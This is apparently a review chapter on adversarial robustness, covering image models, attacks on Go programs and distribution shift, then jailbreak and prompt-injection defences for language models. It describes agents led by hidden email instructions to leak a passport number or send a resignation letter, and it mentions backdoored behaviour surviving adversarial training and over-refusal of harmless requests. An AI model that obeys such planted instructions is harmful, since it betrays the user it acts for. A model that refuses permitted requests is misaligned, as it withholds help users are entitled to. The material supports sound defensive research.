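In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) tested models on 100 ImageNet classes against six attacks that look quite different from ℓ∞ noise: ℓ1 changes, elastic warping, changes to a JPEG file's frequency values, and fog, snow and striped noise placed to do the most damage.

A model's score is its total accuracy at six strengths of an attack, divided by the best total that adversarial training on that attack achieved, and multiplied by 100. A score of 100 means the model does as well as those trained specifically for the attack.

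| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against ℓ∞ | Average score against the six attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, budget of 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, budget of 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, budget of 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, best budget | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| ℓ∞ and ℓ2, best budgets | 68.4% | 81.5 | 50.9 |

Adversarial training helps against unfamiliar attacks, but a larger ℓ∞ budget eventually makes the model less robust against them. A developer who looked only at the ℓ∞ score would choose a budget of 16/255 over 4/255 and lose more than nine points of clean accuracy and almost five points on the other attacks. Training on ℓ2 attacks gave much broader protection, and adding ℓ∞ attacks to that training doubled the compute with almost no gain.

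Kang and colleagues also found that AugMix, which randomly combines simple image alterations without attacking the model, raised an ordinary ResNet-50's average score from 13.2 to 23.2. That is far less protection than adversarial training gives, but the model's clean accuracy also rose slightly.

*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of this question and covers 706 robust models. Of its six unseen attacks, one has a larger ℓ∞ budget, one uses a different norm, one recolours the image and one warps it. The other two limit the change by perceptual distance, which uses a neural network's features to estimate how different two images look.

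Robust accuracy under the training attack predicted robustness to other ℓp budgets and norms fairly well. On CIFAR-10, it barely predicted robustness to warping or to the stronger of the two perceptual attacks. For example, the WideResNet-70-16 trained on 50 million synthetic images scored about 71% under the usual attack but averaged only 35.8% over the six unseen attacks. An older model, ranked 70th under the usual attack at 53.8%, averaged 46.2% over the same six.

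Li and colleagues also compared training methods designed for broader protection:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the usual ℓ∞ attack | Average under four attacks outside ℓp |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.4% | 49.4% | 19.1% |
| Four attack types, average loss | 86.8% | 39.9% | 25.0% |
| Perceptual attacks | 71.6% | 28.6% | 48.4% |
| Perceptual attacks and variation regularisation | 72.5% | 29.4% | 55.0% |

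Variation regularisation penalises a model when its features vary widely across the changes an attacker could make. Combined with perceptual attacks, it gave by far the best protection against attacks outside ℓp, but accuracy under the usual attack fell by 20 points and clean accuracy by 11. The comparison is less exact because the PGD model was a smaller network than the others.

Some of these attacks were not really unforeseen. Two of the four test attacks use the same kind of perceptual limit as the perceptual training. The method with four attack types was trained on both recolouring and warping, but still averaged only 25.0%.

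### New attacks on superhuman Go programs

Adversarial attacks can beat strong programs for the board game Go, even though robustness should be easier to achieve in Go than elsewhere. The best programs play far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and playing well doesn't require giving up robustness. Earlier researchers trained an attacker that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source program, in 97% of games. The attacker plays poorly by human standards, but it leads KataGo to form a ring of connected stones and then captures the ring. People easily learn to avoid this "cyclic" attack.

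Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had started a small share of its practice games from hand-written positions that showed the cyclic attack.
- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds.
- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the architecture.

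They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The attackers could query the program's network but couldn't see its weights or use its gradients. In the table, search means the number of positions the program examines before each move. The original kind of network needs no more than 64 to play at a superhuman level.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Program's search | Attacker's training compute, as a share of the program's |
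|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| Nine rounds | 81% | 512 | Less than 5% |
| Nine rounds, with the last attacker trained for longer | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |

The transformer lost 78% of its games to a new attacker, even when it searched 65,536 positions. A later version of KataGo, trained on more hand-written positions, lost 56% with the same amount of search. Most successful attackers still used a ring of stones, but changed its shape or the stones inside it. The attacker in the first row found a new way to get KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, after which the rules stop KataGo from recapturing.

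The defences did make attacks harder. After nine rounds, the program beat the earlier attackers in nearly every game, and the attacker that won 81% of games at a search of 512 won only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues concluded that defending against a fixed attack takes little compute, and that training against enough different attacks might eventually work. Finding those attacks takes much more compute. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much as training the defender.

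These win rates show that a model can learn to beat every attacker it trained against and still miss a simple principle behind their attacks, even when it performs far above human level. They can't predict how an image classifier will do, because Go positions are too different from photographs.

### Why adversarial training helps with noise and hurts in fog

Adversarial training helps with some distribution shifts and hurts with others. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* compares two networks of the same architecture on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, averaging over five levels of severity:

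| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.26% | 87.25% |
| Glass blur | 56.77% | 80.17% |
| Shot noise | 67.73% | 82.75% |
| Pixelation | 73.17% | 85.31% |
| Contrast | 82.25% | 77.00% |
| Fog | 89.97% | 72.63% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77.28% | 80.95% |

The explanation is based on spatial frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes across an image, such as from a bright sky to dark ground, and high frequencies are abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. Noise adds a lot of high-frequency content and blur removes it, while fog and reduced contrast mostly alter low frequencies. Adversarial training makes the network ignore high frequencies and rely on low ones, so it does better on images with noise or blur and worse on images with fog or reduced contrast.

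Researchers tested an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one with noise of a fixed size, limited to certain frequencies. With noise in only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network had less than half the error rate of the adversarially trained one. With high-frequency noise, the adversarially trained network did much better.

Training on random noise with the same frequencies as fog cut accuracy in the heaviest fog from 74.29% to 46.26%. If frequency were the whole explanation, this training should have helped. The researchers suggest that a network can't easily learn to ignore low frequencies because they carry so much of the information in natural images.

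Whether adversarial training helps overall depends on how the results are combined. It raised average accuracy on corrupted images by almost four points. But it scored 8% worse than the ordinary network on a common measure that divides its error on each corruption by the ordinary network's, because errors rose several-fold on corruptions the ordinary network handled easily. AutoAugment, a set of image alterations chosen to improve clean accuracy, did better on both measures. It averaged 86.13% on the corrupted images and kept clean accuracy at 96.93%, though it isn't a defence against attackers.

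### Attacks on shifted images

An attacker may also target images that differ from the training data, such as a photograph taken in fog. Li and colleagues tested this with 15 corruptions and four natural variants of each dataset. For CIFAR-10 models trained against ℓ∞ attacks, accuracy under attack was an average of 18 points lower on the shifted images than on ordinary test images. For ImageNet models, it was 27 points lower.

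Models with higher robust accuracy on the usual test set generally also had higher robust accuracy on shifted images, but their accuracy fell by more points. For most shifts, the relationship was nearly linear. Extending the lines to a model with perfect robust accuracy on the usual test set gives a predicted robust accuracy on shifted images of only 66% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for ImageNet. On ImageNet, a model with ten more points of robust accuracy on the usual test set has only about one more point on foggy images.

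These ceilings are predictions about current methods, and they assume a perfect score that no existing model is close to reaching. The straight line also doesn't fit some models. One method's robust accuracy fell by 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average drop of nine points.

### Robust CLIP on natural variation

Adversarial fine-tuning can make a broadly pre-trained model less reliable on unusual images. Jia and colleagues found that robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most of their tests on natural variation, including ImageNet-A. Robust CLIP scored 31.6% on 1,000 photographs of objects with misleading words attached, such as a sticker naming a different object.

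A third test used animal pictures made by an image generator. A search algorithm reworded the generator's prompts, adding details such as fog or clothing, until the pictures fooled a classifier. Ordinary CLIP scored only 38.25% on these pictures, so it too has serious weaknesses. These pictures and the misleading stickers are not strictly natural shifts, because someone designed them to cause errors.

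SigLIP2, a newer family of image-text models that don't use adversarial training, had the best overall results. Jia and colleagues suggest that its broader training data may be the reason, but SigLIP2 also uses a different loss. Their results fit the earlier finding that brief adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet weakens CLIP on other datasets. They don't show that adversarial training must have this effect, because the audit didn't include a model such as ΔCLIP, which was adversarially trained throughout pre-training.

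### Effective robustness

A model can score higher on shifted photographs simply because it is a better classifier. To separate this effect from robustness, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compares a model's accuracy on shifted photographs with the accuracy expected of an ordinary model with the same clean accuracy.

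They plotted the clean accuracy of ordinary ImageNet models against their accuracy on a shifted test set and fitted a line, β. A model's effective robustness is the distance between its shifted accuracy and the line:

$$\rho=\text{shifted accuracy}-\beta(\text{clean accuracy}).$$

Take two models from their paper, and suppose that the line predicts 68% shifted accuracy for a model with 80% clean accuracy and 79% for one with 90%:

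| Model | Clean accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Predicted by the line | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 75% | 68% | +7 points |
| B | 90% | 76% | 79% | −3 points |

Model A is more robust in this sense, but B is slightly more accurate on the shifted photographs. Taori and colleagues therefore also use relative robustness, which is the change in a model's accuracy on shifted data after it is hardened. If A were a hardened version of B, its relative robustness would be −1 point, and a developer who cared only about that accuracy would do better to keep B.

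Taori and colleagues tested models on sets of nearly identical neighbouring video frames and scored each model on its worst result in each set. On two video datasets, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 and 4.9 points, but for ResNet-50 models, relative robustness averaged −8.5 and −0.7 points. Adversarial training made predictions steadier from frame to frame, but the loss of clean accuracy outweighed the benefit.

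Across 204 ImageNet models, most methods for improving robustness gave no effective robustness on natural shifts. Robustness to artificial changes, such as added noise, at best weakly predicted robustness on new photographs. The main exception was training on much more varied data, but the gains were small and inconsistent. Models trained on a billion Instagram images gained about 1.5 points, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images from a Google collection lost 0.23.

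Effective robustness is meaningful only where clean accuracy predicts accuracy under shift. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) finds such trends for many natural shifts but not all. The trend for ordinary models isn't useful for ℓ∞ attacks, because nearly all of these models score close to zero under attack, whatever their clean accuracy. Li and colleagues instead fit the line for attacks to adversarially trained models.

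### CLIP and weight averaging

CLIP came after Taori and colleagues' study and had much stronger results. It made the large gains on natural shifts described earlier without training on ImageNet's labelled photographs. Even if overlap with the test sets explains some of those gains, CLIP is the best evidence in this literature that broad pre-training can give large effective robustness.

Fine-tuning can remove part of this advantage, as it did in Nam and colleagues' tests, so a developer who fine-tunes a model to raise its accuracy on one task may lose accuracy elsewhere.

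WiSE-FT, which Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues introduced in *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models* (2021), reduces this loss by averaging the weights of the two models:

$$\theta=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}}+\alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

The parameter α interpolates each weight between its value in the original CLIP (α = 0) and its value in the fine-tuned model (α = 1). If a weight moves from 0.20 to 0.30 during fine-tuning, an α of 0.5 sets it to 0.25. Averaging works here because fine-tuning starts from the original model and doesn't move the weights far, whereas averaging two unrelated networks would usually produce a model that doesn't work.

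Wortsman and colleagues found that the averaged model was more accurate on shifted images than the fine-tuned one and stayed highly accurate on the new task. Unlike MixedNUTS, which runs two classifiers on every image, WiSE-FT produces a single network that takes no more compute to run than the fine-tuned one. The developer still has to choose α, and the best value for a given shift is hard to know without images from that shift. There is also no reason to expect that averaging two models with no resistance to attacks will produce a robust one.

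### When ordinary pre-training helps

*Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry, 2024) found that broad pre-training can help a model extrapolate to kinds of images that are missing from the new dataset. Pre-training generally doesn't help when the model fails under distribution shift because it learned a misleading association from that dataset.

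To illustrate the difference, suppose a developer fine-tunes a linear model to tell cows from camels in daytime photographs. Each input value is +1 or −1, or 0 if absent. One value describes the animal's shape and matches the label in 80% of the photographs. Another describes the background and matches the label in 90%, because most cows are on grass and most camels are on sand. A third is useful only at night and is 0 in every daytime photograph.

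If the errors in shape and background are independent, the weights that minimize squared error are about 0.28 for shape and 0.67 for background, so the model follows the background whenever the two disagree. It is right 90% of the time on photographs like the training set, but only 50% of the time where the background is unrelated to the animal. Using shape alone would have given 80% accuracy in both cases.

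Pre-training doesn't prevent this, because both values vary in the new data and, with enough fine-tuning, the model reaches the same two weights from any starting point. But the night-time value is always 0 during fine-tuning, so its weight gets no gradient and stays at its pre-trained value. A model trained from scratch would leave that weight at zero and have nothing useful to rely on at night.

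A developer who expects night photographs should therefore look for a backbone that was trained on similar ones. If the developer instead suspects that backgrounds are misleading the model, the new dataset should be changed. For example, if cows and camels appeared equally often on grass and sand, the model would give the background zero weight and be right 80% of the time whatever the background. In a deep network, fine-tuning can also distort features for images that the new dataset lacks, so even the backbone's benefit for extrapolation isn't guaranteed.

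### Tests that cover only part of the range

One successful attack proves that a model is vulnerable, but passing these tests shows only that it withstood the listed attacks and shifts at the strengths tested. No list is complete, so a model that passes may still have weaknesses.

The choice of attack strengths matters as much as the choice of attacks. Kang and colleagues tested a model trained on ℓ2 attacks that seemed to resist slight elastic warping but failed when the warping was stronger. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports the same problem for distribution shifts. One model can beat another at a certain severity and lose its lead when the shift becomes slightly stronger. This also happens with large pre-trained models.

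Once developers train on the items in a test, it no longer measures how a model handles unfamiliar attacks or data. Kang and colleagues therefore ask developers not to train on their six attacks. The researchers who tested AutoAugment on corrupted images first removed its brightness and contrast changes, because both were in the test. Even then, a developer who compares many models on the same test and keeps the best one is partly fitting the model to that test. A separate set of attacks and shifts, unused until the final evaluation, gives a fairer estimate.

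## Hardening language models in research and in deployed products

Developers train chatbots to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and attackers use jailbreaks, which are wordings meant to get an answer anyway. In another attack, indirect prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in emails or web pages that a model reads for a user. Developers use adversarial training against both attacks, but have had to adapt it because text differs from images in several ways.

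### What changes with text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An attacker can shift a colour value in an image by 1/255, but can only keep a token or swap it for another, and so cannot take a small step in the direction of the gradient. There are also far more possible changes than anyone could test. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are about $10^{89}$ ways to add 20 tokens to a request.

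Attackers on language models also aren't limited to small changes. A photograph of a cat nearly always still shows a cat after each pixel is changed by up to 8/255 of its range. In text, changing one word can make a harmful request harmless, and an attacker can reword a harmful request completely while still asking for the same thing.

Errors are also harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. A classifier's error is a wrong label, but a language model can give many different harmful answers. Researchers usually use another language model to judge the answers, and this judge makes mistakes. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, estimated that in some cases most of the attacks their judge counted as successful may have failed.

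### Training on prompts found by search

The most direct approach is to search for prompts that get harmful answers from the model and train it to refuse them. R2D2 (Mazeika and colleagues, 2024) does this by searching for extra tokens that make a harmful answer more likely. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) describes R2D2 as the first adversarial training method to make language models more robust to a variety of attacks.

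The training loss applies the min-max idea to harmful requests and adds a separate term for usefulness. In the form that Xhonneux and colleagues use, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{D_h}\big[\log p_\theta(y_h\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(y_s\mid x+\delta)\big]}_{\text{safety}}\ \underbrace{-\ \mathbb{E}_{D_u}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{usefulness}}.$$

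The dataset $D_h$ contains harmful requests $x$, each with a harmful answer $y_h$ and a safe answer $y_s$, such as a refusal. The attack $\delta$ is the change that maximizes the probability of the harmful answer. The dataset $D_u$ contains unattacked ordinary requests with good answers $y$.

Suppose the model, under attack, gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.6 and the safe one 0.2. The safety term is then log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. If training changes the probabilities to 0.01 and 0.9, the term falls to about −4.5. It keeps falling as the harmful answer's probability approaches zero, so Xhonneux and colleagues add cut-offs to stop training from pushing the term too far. Without the usefulness term, the model could do well in training by refusing everything. Mazeika and colleagues found they needed the usefulness term to prevent this.

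The search takes a great deal of computation. R2D2 uses 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes to produce one attacked prompt. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) cites this computation as the reason researchers turned to attacks inside the model.

### Perturbing the model's word vectors

A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Xhonneux and colleagues attack these numbers instead of the text. Their program follows the gradient for ten steps and moves each token's embedding by at most 5% to 10% of the average embedding's size. The altered embeddings usually match no real token, so nobody could type this attack, but it gives developers back a usable gradient and a limit on the size of the change.

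They tested two versions, CAT and CAPO. CAT uses the loss above. CAPO uses no separate usefulness data and instead discourages the model from moving far from its original preferences between answers. By their count, R2D2 took 299 times as many forward and backward passes as CAPO over a whole training run, and about 700 times as many as CAT. One update on an A100 graphics processor took 1,568 seconds with R2D2 and 3.2 seconds with CAT or CAPO.

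The protection carried over to attacks made of real text. One such attack, in which another language model keeps rewriting the harmful request, looking for a version that works, succeeded 40% of the time against a version of Zephyr-7B trained with R2D2 and 10% of the time against one trained with CAT. After CAPO training, the small model Phi-3-mini resisted every attack in the main tests. However, those tests used only 40 harmful requests, and a model that an attack defeats 2% of the time would still have about a 45% chance of resisting it on all 40.

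To check that the attacks mattered, Xhonneux and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma, a small Google model, with the same loss but no perturbation, and found no gain in robustness. Training with one attack step instead of ten gave similar robustness and slightly lower usefulness. They also found a correlation of 0.99 between models' resistance to embedding attacks and to a gradient-guided search over real tokens. The reported p-value implies that the correlation is based on about four models, so it only weakly supports testing with embedding attacks instead of real ones.

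Some later methods combine both kinds of attack. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes MixAT, which adds some attacks on real tokens to embedding attacks and takes about as long to run as CAT.

### Perturbing deeper layers

Latent adversarial training alters the activations in a network's later layers. Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that these layers represent more abstract features, so attacking them may reach harmful abilities that ordinary fine-tuning only suppresses. They use PGD with an ℓ2 budget at four layers spread through the network, and choose changes that push the model towards a particular harmful answer.

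They compared ordinary refusal training of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, with a combination of refusal training and attacks on both embeddings and deeper layers:

| Measure | Original model | Refusal training | With internal attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of repeated rewriting | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Success of supplying the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Success of gradient-guided token search | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
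| Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

The internal attacks improved robustness on all three tests but lowered general knowledge scores by about 2.5 points. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of attacking deeper layers from that of attacking embeddings. On the older Llama-2-7B, adding attacks on deeper layers to embedding attacks gave the best average robustness. Both methods took 9 times as many passes as refusal training alone, while R2D2 took 6,558 times as many. Sheshadri and colleagues still manually found prompts that got past their hardened Llama-3 models.

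Adversarial training can also hide a planted behaviour without removing it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues in which adversarial training even strengthened such a behaviour.

### A theory of why embedding attacks help

It isn't obvious why training on altered embeddings should protect a model from altered text. In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) tried to explain this using linear transformers, the simplified networks that Kumano studied. Their model sees $N$ solved examples of a linear regression problem and predicts the answer for a new input. An attacker can move the inputs of the last $M$ examples by up to ρ each. Training instead moves the examples' embeddings by up to ε.

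They proved that the trained model's average squared error under attack is at most a constant plus a multiple of

$$\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i\sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}.$$

The $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix that turns inputs into embeddings, and they measure how much the matrix stretches inputs in different directions. A larger training budget ε increases the denominator, which lowers the limit on the error.

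The theorem is weaker than Fu and Wang's claim that it "clearly explains" why embedding attacks work. It gives only an upper limit on the error, and part of that limit is a constant that a larger budget can't remove. The singular values are those of the trained matrix, so they may also change with ε. Fu and Wang also replaced the true adversarial loss with a larger one to make the problem solvable.

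The formula does suggest a way to improve training. Take a matrix with singular values of 3 and 1, and let ε be 1. Leaving out the factor for the attack, the fraction is (81 + 1)/(1 + 1), or 41. With singular values of 2 and 2, which have the same average, it is (16 + 16)/(16 + 1), or about 1.9. Fu and Wang's method, ER-CAT, therefore adds a penalty to CAT's loss that grows as the singular values spread apart:

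$$\beta\sum_i(\sigma_i-\bar\sigma)^2.$$

They tested it on six models with six attacks. For usefulness, a judge model compared each model's answers with those of an older OpenAI model, and a score of 50% means that the two were equally good. This table gives the average success rate of the six attacks first and usefulness second:

| Model | Original | CAT | ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60.1%, 76.9% | 7.6%, 36.7% | 10.9%, 65.1% |
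| Mistral-7B | 59.8%, 91.0% | 4.9%, 15.8% | 5.8%, 29.1% |
| Llama-2-7B | 21.2%, 86.7% | 12.4%, 67.5% | 5.7%, 65.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.5%, 86.0% | 2.1%, 45.7% | 2.5%, 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8%, 91.1% | 12.5%, 77.1% | 9.0%, 74.1% |
| Gemma-2B | 21.7%, 64.0% | 6.1%, 41.8% | 6.3%, 40.4% |

Compared with CAT, ER-CAT made Vicuna much more useful but slightly less robust, and made Llama-2 more robust at almost the same usefulness. Llama-3.1 and Gemma were less useful and, on average, slightly less robust with ER-CAT than with CAT. Fu and Wang conclude that ER-CAT gives a better trade-off, but these results are mixed.

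The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the new penalty, because Fu and Wang multiplied the safety term by 0.5 for CAT and by 0.1 for ER-CAT. Giving safety less weight could by itself make a model more useful and slightly less robust, as Vicuna and Mistral became. When Fu and Wang varied β between 0.2 and 1 on two models, they found no clear trend.

### Needless refusals and weaker answers

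The table also shows that adversarial training with embedding attacks (CAT) lowered every model's usefulness score, by 14 points for Qwen2.5 and 75 for Mistral. Either method took only 13 to 18 minutes to train the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so at this size the loss of usefulness is a bigger concern than the compute.

Part of the loss comes from refusing harmless requests. Xhonneux and colleagues found that the R2D2 version of Zephyr refused "Tell me a story" but answered when they asked politely. The harmful requests in its training data were mostly blunt commands, and the model had partly learned to refuse that style. For the same reason, polite wording also got it to answer harmful requests.

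Common benchmarks can miss this problem because many leave out the formatting that marks a prompt as part of a conversation. A model that refuses most requests in a chat may answer normally without that formatting. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore wrote 40 harmless requests in the style of the harmful ones and sent them to the models as chat messages. The models refused far fewer of these requests after training with CAT or CAPO than after training with R2D2.

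Sheshadri and colleagues measured smaller drops in compliance on Llama-2. The original model answered 97.6% of harmless requests worded like harmful ones. This fell to 93.6% with ordinary refusal training and 93.8% with R2D2, but only to 96.2% with training against attacks on embeddings and deeper layers, so stronger adversarial training doesn't always lead to more needless refusals.

### Whether refusals survive further training

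Developers often fine-tune a finished model for a new use, and this can undo its safety training. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reports that Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo became more willing to answer harmful requests after fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data with no harmful content. Robust image backbones similarly lost most of their robustness when developers fully fine-tuned them on unaltered images.

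Later stages of a developer's own training can have a similar effect. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) studied Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters whose developers published a version from each stage. The developers started with a base model, fine-tuned it on example answers, trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally used reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

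Ehghaghi and colleagues measured robustness as the computing an attacker needs. A forward pass through a model with $N$ parameters on $L$ tokens takes about $2NL$ arithmetic operations, and they added up the operations for the attack, the model's answers and the judge. This allows a fair comparison between an attack that needs thousands of passes and one that needs only a few. The table gives the trillions of operations per request needed to reach a 50% success rate, followed by the success rate after ten attempts:

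| Training stage | Gradient-guided search | Rewriting by another model | Ready-made templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3, 100% | 11.2, 100% | 9.2, 100% |
| Example answers | Not reached, 31% | Not reached, 42% | 52.4, 50% |
| Better and worse answers | 521.2, 52% | 79.9, 75% | 40.9, 67% |
| Reinforcement learning | 503.6, 54% | 72.4, 79% | 25.7, 90% |

The model was most robust after the stage in which it learned from example answers. By the end of training, the attack templates' success rate had risen from 50% to 90%, and they needed only half as much computation to reach 50%. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that robustness fell because the preference data contained too few attacks and the final stage rewarded correct results but not careful refusals. They didn't test these explanations separately.

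The ratios in this table are more reliable than the absolute amounts. By the study's own formula, a single pass of about 2,000 tokens through its 8-billion-parameter judge should take about 32 trillion operations, which is more than the total reported for two of the attacks on the base model. The study also used no attacks designed for a particular defence, so a determined attacker might need less computing than the study reports.

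Measuring robustness by the computing an attack needs can also make larger models look more robust than they are. Reaching 50% with gradient-guided search took 20 times as much computing on Qwen2.5-7B as on the 0.5-billion-parameter version. But each pass through the larger model takes about 14 times as much computing, so most of the increase comes from its size. With templates, the larger model took only 2.8 times as much.

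Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training on adversarial requests in ordinary language. This training cut the success rate of repeated rewriting from 98% to 75%, but raised the success rate of gradient-guided search from 36% to 67%. As with image models, training against one kind of attack can leave a model weaker against another.

These experiments show that later training can erode safety training in general. None of them included further fine-tuning of a model hardened with CAT or latent adversarial training, so it is uncertain how long the protection from those methods lasts.

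### Google's training against hidden instructions

Giving an assistant access to a user's email or calendar lets attackers plant instructions in the text it reads. Suppose a user asks for a summary of unread messages, and one message contains an instruction to send the user's passport number to a stranger. A model that can't reliably separate the user's instructions from the text it is reading may follow that instruction. The attack's success is easier to judge than a jailbreak's, because the model either sends the private information or doesn't.

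Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore such instructions:

1. They generated many realistic conversations involving different tools and different kinds of private information.
2. They used automated attacks to write hidden instructions that made the model misbehave, and then had a language model expand these into thousands of varied examples.
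3. They produced good answers by adding a warning about private information to the prompt, and kept only answers that carried out the user's request and ignored the hidden instruction.
4. They fine-tuned the model on these examples without the need for a warning, and also used reinforcement learning.

They then ran new attacks directly against Gemini 2.5, with no filters around it. The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool. TAP and Actor-Critic write instructions in ordinary language and refine them after each failure, while Beam Search adds strings of random tokens. The best instruction that each attack found had these success rates at extracting passport numbers:

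| Tool and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average attack success rate fell from 89% to 42%. Random-token attacks almost stopped working, even with the calendar tool, but the strongest plain-language attack still nearly always succeeded with that tool. Gemini 2.5 is more capable than Gemini 2.0, so adversarial training isn't the only difference between the columns. Shi and colleagues found that models that follow instructions better can be easier to attack, and suggest that this partly offset the benefit of the training.

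Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness if they had tested it only on old attacks. They collected 1,799 prompts with hidden instructions that they had optimised against Gemini 2.0, using five tools absent from the adversarial training. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

Shi and colleagues also argue that adversarial training need not make a model less useful. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was adversarially trained, scored 1392 on a public leaderboard where people compare chatbots' answers, about level with other leading models at the time. However, measuring how the training affected its usefulness would require comparing it with the same model without adversarial training.

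### OpenAI's browsing agent

OpenAI has trained its browsing agent in a similar way. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a language model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to attack the agent by writing hidden instructions. Before settling on an attack, this model can test a draft in a simulator that shows how the agent would reason and act. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that currently defeat it, and repeats the cycle.

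In one example, the attacker placed an email in a user's inbox with instructions for the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and resigned on the user's behalf. OpenAI used this attack to strengthen its defences and gave all Atlas users a newly trained version of the agent.

The internal attacker sees the agent's hidden reasoning, which outsiders can't, so it may find weaknesses before they do. But it could miss methods that people think of. The post is good evidence that OpenAI uses adversarial training in a product, but it doesn't show how much the training helped, because OpenAI gives no success rates from before or after. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. When the browser launched, OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called it an "unsolved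 security problem", as Fortune (2025) reported.

### Telling the training apart from the filters

Companies also protect their models with other defences, such as filters that check requests and answers, monitors that watch for attacks, and safety instructions in the prompt. OpenAI describes safety training as one layer among several. A low attack success rate against the finished product shows how well the layers together resist the tested attacks, but not how much the training contributed.

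Testing each layer separately can answer that question. Shi and colleagues came close with the strongest attack on Gemini's calendar tool:

| Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0, no defence | 100% |
| Gemini 2.0 with a warning in the prompt | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5, adversarially trained | 94.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 with the warning | 6.2% |

A short warning helped far more in this test than adversarial training. Combining the two worked best, although the model also changed between the second and fourth rows. The warning has a drawback, because it forbids the model from revealing private information even when the user may want to share it.

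According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes prompt injection results with and without added safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, even without safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its screen and used extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

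A report should state how many attempts the attacker had, because the success rate depends on it. Some cases also seem much harder to attack than others, because if each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The difference between 78.6% and 57.1% measures the effect of the safeguards. Measuring the effect of the model's training would require a comparison with a version without that training.

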